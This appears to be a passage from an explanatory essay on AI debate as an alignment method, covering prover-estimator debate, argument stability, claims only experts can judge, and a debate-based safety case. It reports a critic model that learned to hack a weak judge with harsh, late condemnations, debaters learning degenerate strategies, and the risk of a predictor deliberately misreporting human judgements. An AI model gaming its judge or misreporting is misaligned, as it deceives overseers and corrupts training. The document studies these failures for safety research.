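Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob has to find the false one. Under these rules, he can instead say that each subclaim is 75% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, so on average she gains nothing unless she knows better than Bob where the mistake is.

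The proof shows that a Bob who can do this exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, if each claim has few subclaims. For *q* subclaims, the bound on his computing contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof doesn't show how to train him, because it uses the true answers to construct him.

This protection makes the honest Alice's task harder. Bob can also attack a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every subclaim, so her argument has to survive small doubts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls an argument ρ-stable if doubts of at most ε about each subclaim can overturn the claim that the subclaims support with probability at most ρε.

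Suppose a claim rests on eight true subclaims and fails only if at least *m* of them are false. With a doubt of at most ε about each, the expected number of false subclaims is at most 8ε, so the chance of *m* or more is at most 8ε/*m*. The ratio ρ is 8 if every subclaim is essential and 2 if four would have to fail. The number of debates training needs to get a useful signal grows like ρ<sup>*d*</sup> over *d* rounds. For three rounds, that is about 8 debates when ρ is 2 and 512 when ρ is 8, which is no better than picking branches at random.

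Evidence from many sources tends to be stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which makes ρ equal to 4. A long mathematical proof is usually unstable, since one false step ruins it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. The June 2025 version defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem. Three researchers who joined later found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains their proof.

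None of this makes the human's answer at the leaf more reliable. The theorem defines the "correct" answer as the one that human judgements would support if somebody worked through the whole argument. If people are wrong about the leaves, the theorem guarantees that training rewards the wrong answer.

Under this protocol, the harm an expert-only leaf does depends on whether laypeople guess at it or share a wrong intuition about it. If they can only guess, Bob's best estimate of their answer is 50%, and Alice can't gain by calling that too high or too low. An honest Alice may still lose a good argument if it needs every subclaim to hold, because one coin toss among them makes the whole result a coin toss. If the argument fails only when four of its eight subclaims fail, it can survive one such leaf. But suppose laypeople share a wrong intuition and accept a false claim 90% of the time. A Bob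 who truthfully says the claim is 5% likely to be true loses heavily in the last round, when the stakes are highest. Training teaches him to say 90%, and the two debaters then agree on something false.

Stability is only a limited help here. An argument that can lose three subclaims survives one misjudged leaf, but one misunderstanding about kidneys could affect four leaves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

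Researchers have tried to train the protocol at least once. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, for both roles, with questions about stories that the debaters could read. Stronger AI models judged the leaves by majority vote. The debaters learned degenerate strategies instead of honest ones, and the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou think a bigger model would not have solved the problem, but testing one tiny model can't show this. Anyone who can read the story can judge its leaves, so the failure probably had little to do with specialist knowledge.

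### What a safety case assumes about people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that might sabotage the research it does inside an AI company. In the sketch, the company trains the agent through debate, ideally with the prover–estimator rules, and continues to train it while it works.

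One of the main assumptions is "good human input", which means that people's answers to the questions they are actually asked in debates reward correct claims reliably enough. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, so the concern is systematic error. The sketch uses an AI model to imitate human judges, so people's answers must be close enough to the truth, and the model's answers must be close enough to people's.

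Claims only a specialist can judge threaten the first part of the argument whenever laypeople tend to get them wrong in the same direction. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing this part with trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, though people might do worse in fields without known answers. In those fields, researchers could look for known biases, but they would miss any that nobody has identified. Nobody knows how low the error has to be, either. Buhl and colleagues expect this first part to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to support.

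The system is less useful if nobody can argue step by step for some truths, and unsafe if somebody can argue that way for falsehoods. One way to argue for a falsehood is to let a term, such as "the iceberg", change its meaning between subclaims. A judge who sees only one final subclaim can't notice the change. Cross-examination addresses this, but it isn't part of prover–estimator debate.

The sketch tolerates some errors by limiting the harm each can do. The agent works in an isolated data centre, and the sketch assumes that sabotage would take several bad actions. Before anyone relies on a paper the agent has written, a version of the model debates it repeatedly, and people use the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition works well against random mistakes. If each debate independently missed a flaw 30% of the time, five debates would all miss it 0.24% of the time. But if the judge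 has a firm wrong intuition about the flawed claim, all five may miss it.

### Training against a judge who can't check

*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, a progress report from July 2026, gives an example of what training can do to a weak judge. One copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem and another copy criticised it. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted or rejected the solution. Its verdict decided the reward, and the judge didn't change during training.

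The solutions became more accurate, improving more than when the judge heard no critic but less than when the rewards were based on the correct answers. But in the version with four turns, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 of the 100 training steps, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the solution at first and condemned it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

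A likely reason solutions improved while verdicts got worse is that the training compared each attempt with seven others at the same problem, so only differences in reward mattered. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but later accepts 20% and 5%. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 57.5%, but it still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, so the proposer still has a reason to get the answer right.

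When an argument ends in a claim only an expert can judge and the judge merely guesses, correct and incorrect claims do equally well, so the reward gives debaters no reason to prefer correct ones. Where laypeople prefer the false claim, the reward favours it. The experiment therefore offers some hope where judges are too harsh on both sides, but none where their mistakes favour false claims. The researchers also ran each set of rules only once, and had put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

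Two other experiments had different results on whether more argument helps a weak AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened a judge so that it couldn't solve the problems alone. Letting the first debater answer the critic restored most of the lost accuracy. But in tests on code and logic problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening verdict, and that rebuttals made no difference. Debaters in the first experiment were still learning to exploit the judge, which may be when replies matter most.

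### What to do about a leaf the judge can't settle

When an argument ends in a claim that only an expert can judge, the honest debater can break that claim down further. If ten smaller claims replace it, each with a 5% chance of being expert-only, there is a 40% chance that at least one is. But on average each expansion removes one expert-only claim and creates half of one, so a few rounds should eliminate them. If the chance is 10%, each expansion creates as many as it removes on average. For a concept such as raggedness on an X-ray, where every smaller claim still needs a trained eye, expansion could increase the number of expert-only claims. Even when expansion works, it adds claims to the argument, and the judge has to be more accurate on each one.

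Training the judge takes less time if the claims only an expert can judge cluster by topic. A ten-minute lesson on how muscle affects kidney tests might let a layperson judge dozens of claims. Judges can also learn habits, such as comparing a reason with its conclusion, which accounted for part of the psychologists' advantage over students. But a dishonest debater will look for topics the lessons left out, and a judge would have to become a specialist to settle all of them. None of the debate trials described so far has measured how much an hour's teaching would help.

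The most direct remedy is to send the leaf to a specialist, but this can be expensive. The training run in the *Research update* used 512 debates per step for 100 steps, or 51,200 debates, for an estimated $250. If 5% of those debates ended at an expert-only leaf and a specialist spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 430 hours. If the dishonest debater steered 64% of debates there, they would take about 5,500 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. A specialist who is right 90% of the time also falls short of the 99% accuracy that some trees require. A majority vote of five such specialists would be right 99.1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but it would take five times as many hours.

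Specialists help only while they know enough to settle the claim. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed earlier experiments in which people worked with AI models, and found that the good results were probably due partly to people knowing things that the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. If an AI system makes a discovery that no specialist understands yet, nobody can settle a claim about it directly, although specialists may still be able to judge the smaller claims beneath that one.

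Because specialists can't answer tens of thousands of questions for every training run, a developer could train a model on a few thousand of their answers and have it predict the rest. The *Research update* proposes something similar for human judges generally, but says that developers can be confident only on tasks where people can judge the leaves. On other tasks, success depends on the model generalising well. A predictor would reproduce the specialists' shared mistakes, and debaters would train against it throughout the run, as the critic did against Llama. Buhl and colleagues also raise the risk that the predictor deliberately misreports what people would say. They think a developer could rule this out by showing that the predictor isn't capable enough to deceive, since it doesn't need to be smarter than the people it imitates. That becomes harder to show as those people become more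 expert.

The judge could also decline to answer. If a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and an abstention 0, then abstaining instead of guessing leaves the average reward unchanged and only makes the rewards less noisy. Abstaining matters most when the judge would have been fooled, but the judge has to notice this, and the people who judged detective stories were often sure and wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether weighting raters' answers by their stated confidence would improve training.

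Abstention also lets a dishonest debater avoid losing any debate by steering it to a leaf that nobody will judge. A developer could count an unsettled leaf against whoever needs it to be true, but then an honest debater with a sound specialist argument would lose too.

Irving proposes letting the critic, Bob, challenge the judge's reliability. Before the debate, Bob commits to a rule that picks out questions he thinks people get wrong. The rule may cover at most a share ε of all questions, and when a debate reaches one of them, Bob can replace the human judge's answer with his own. With perfect play on both sides, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives mistakes on any set of questions of that size. An honest Alice then has to find support that doesn't depend on a single kind of claim that only experts can judge.

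Such a rule would be far too long to write down, so a frozen copy of Bob would apply it question by question. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which Irving thinks could be very hard. A commenter also objected that the claims relevant to one narrow question are a tiny share of all questions. Bob could therefore reject everything about one patient's kidneys and still stay far below ε, and no honest argument about her could win.

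Another commenter asked how anyone could choose ε for questions whose answers nobody knows. One reply was to pay teams of experts to spend longer on a sample of these questions, although this requires knowing which ones to sample. The other was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. That would set ε by how many rejections the developer could tolerate, and people might be wrong more often than ε.
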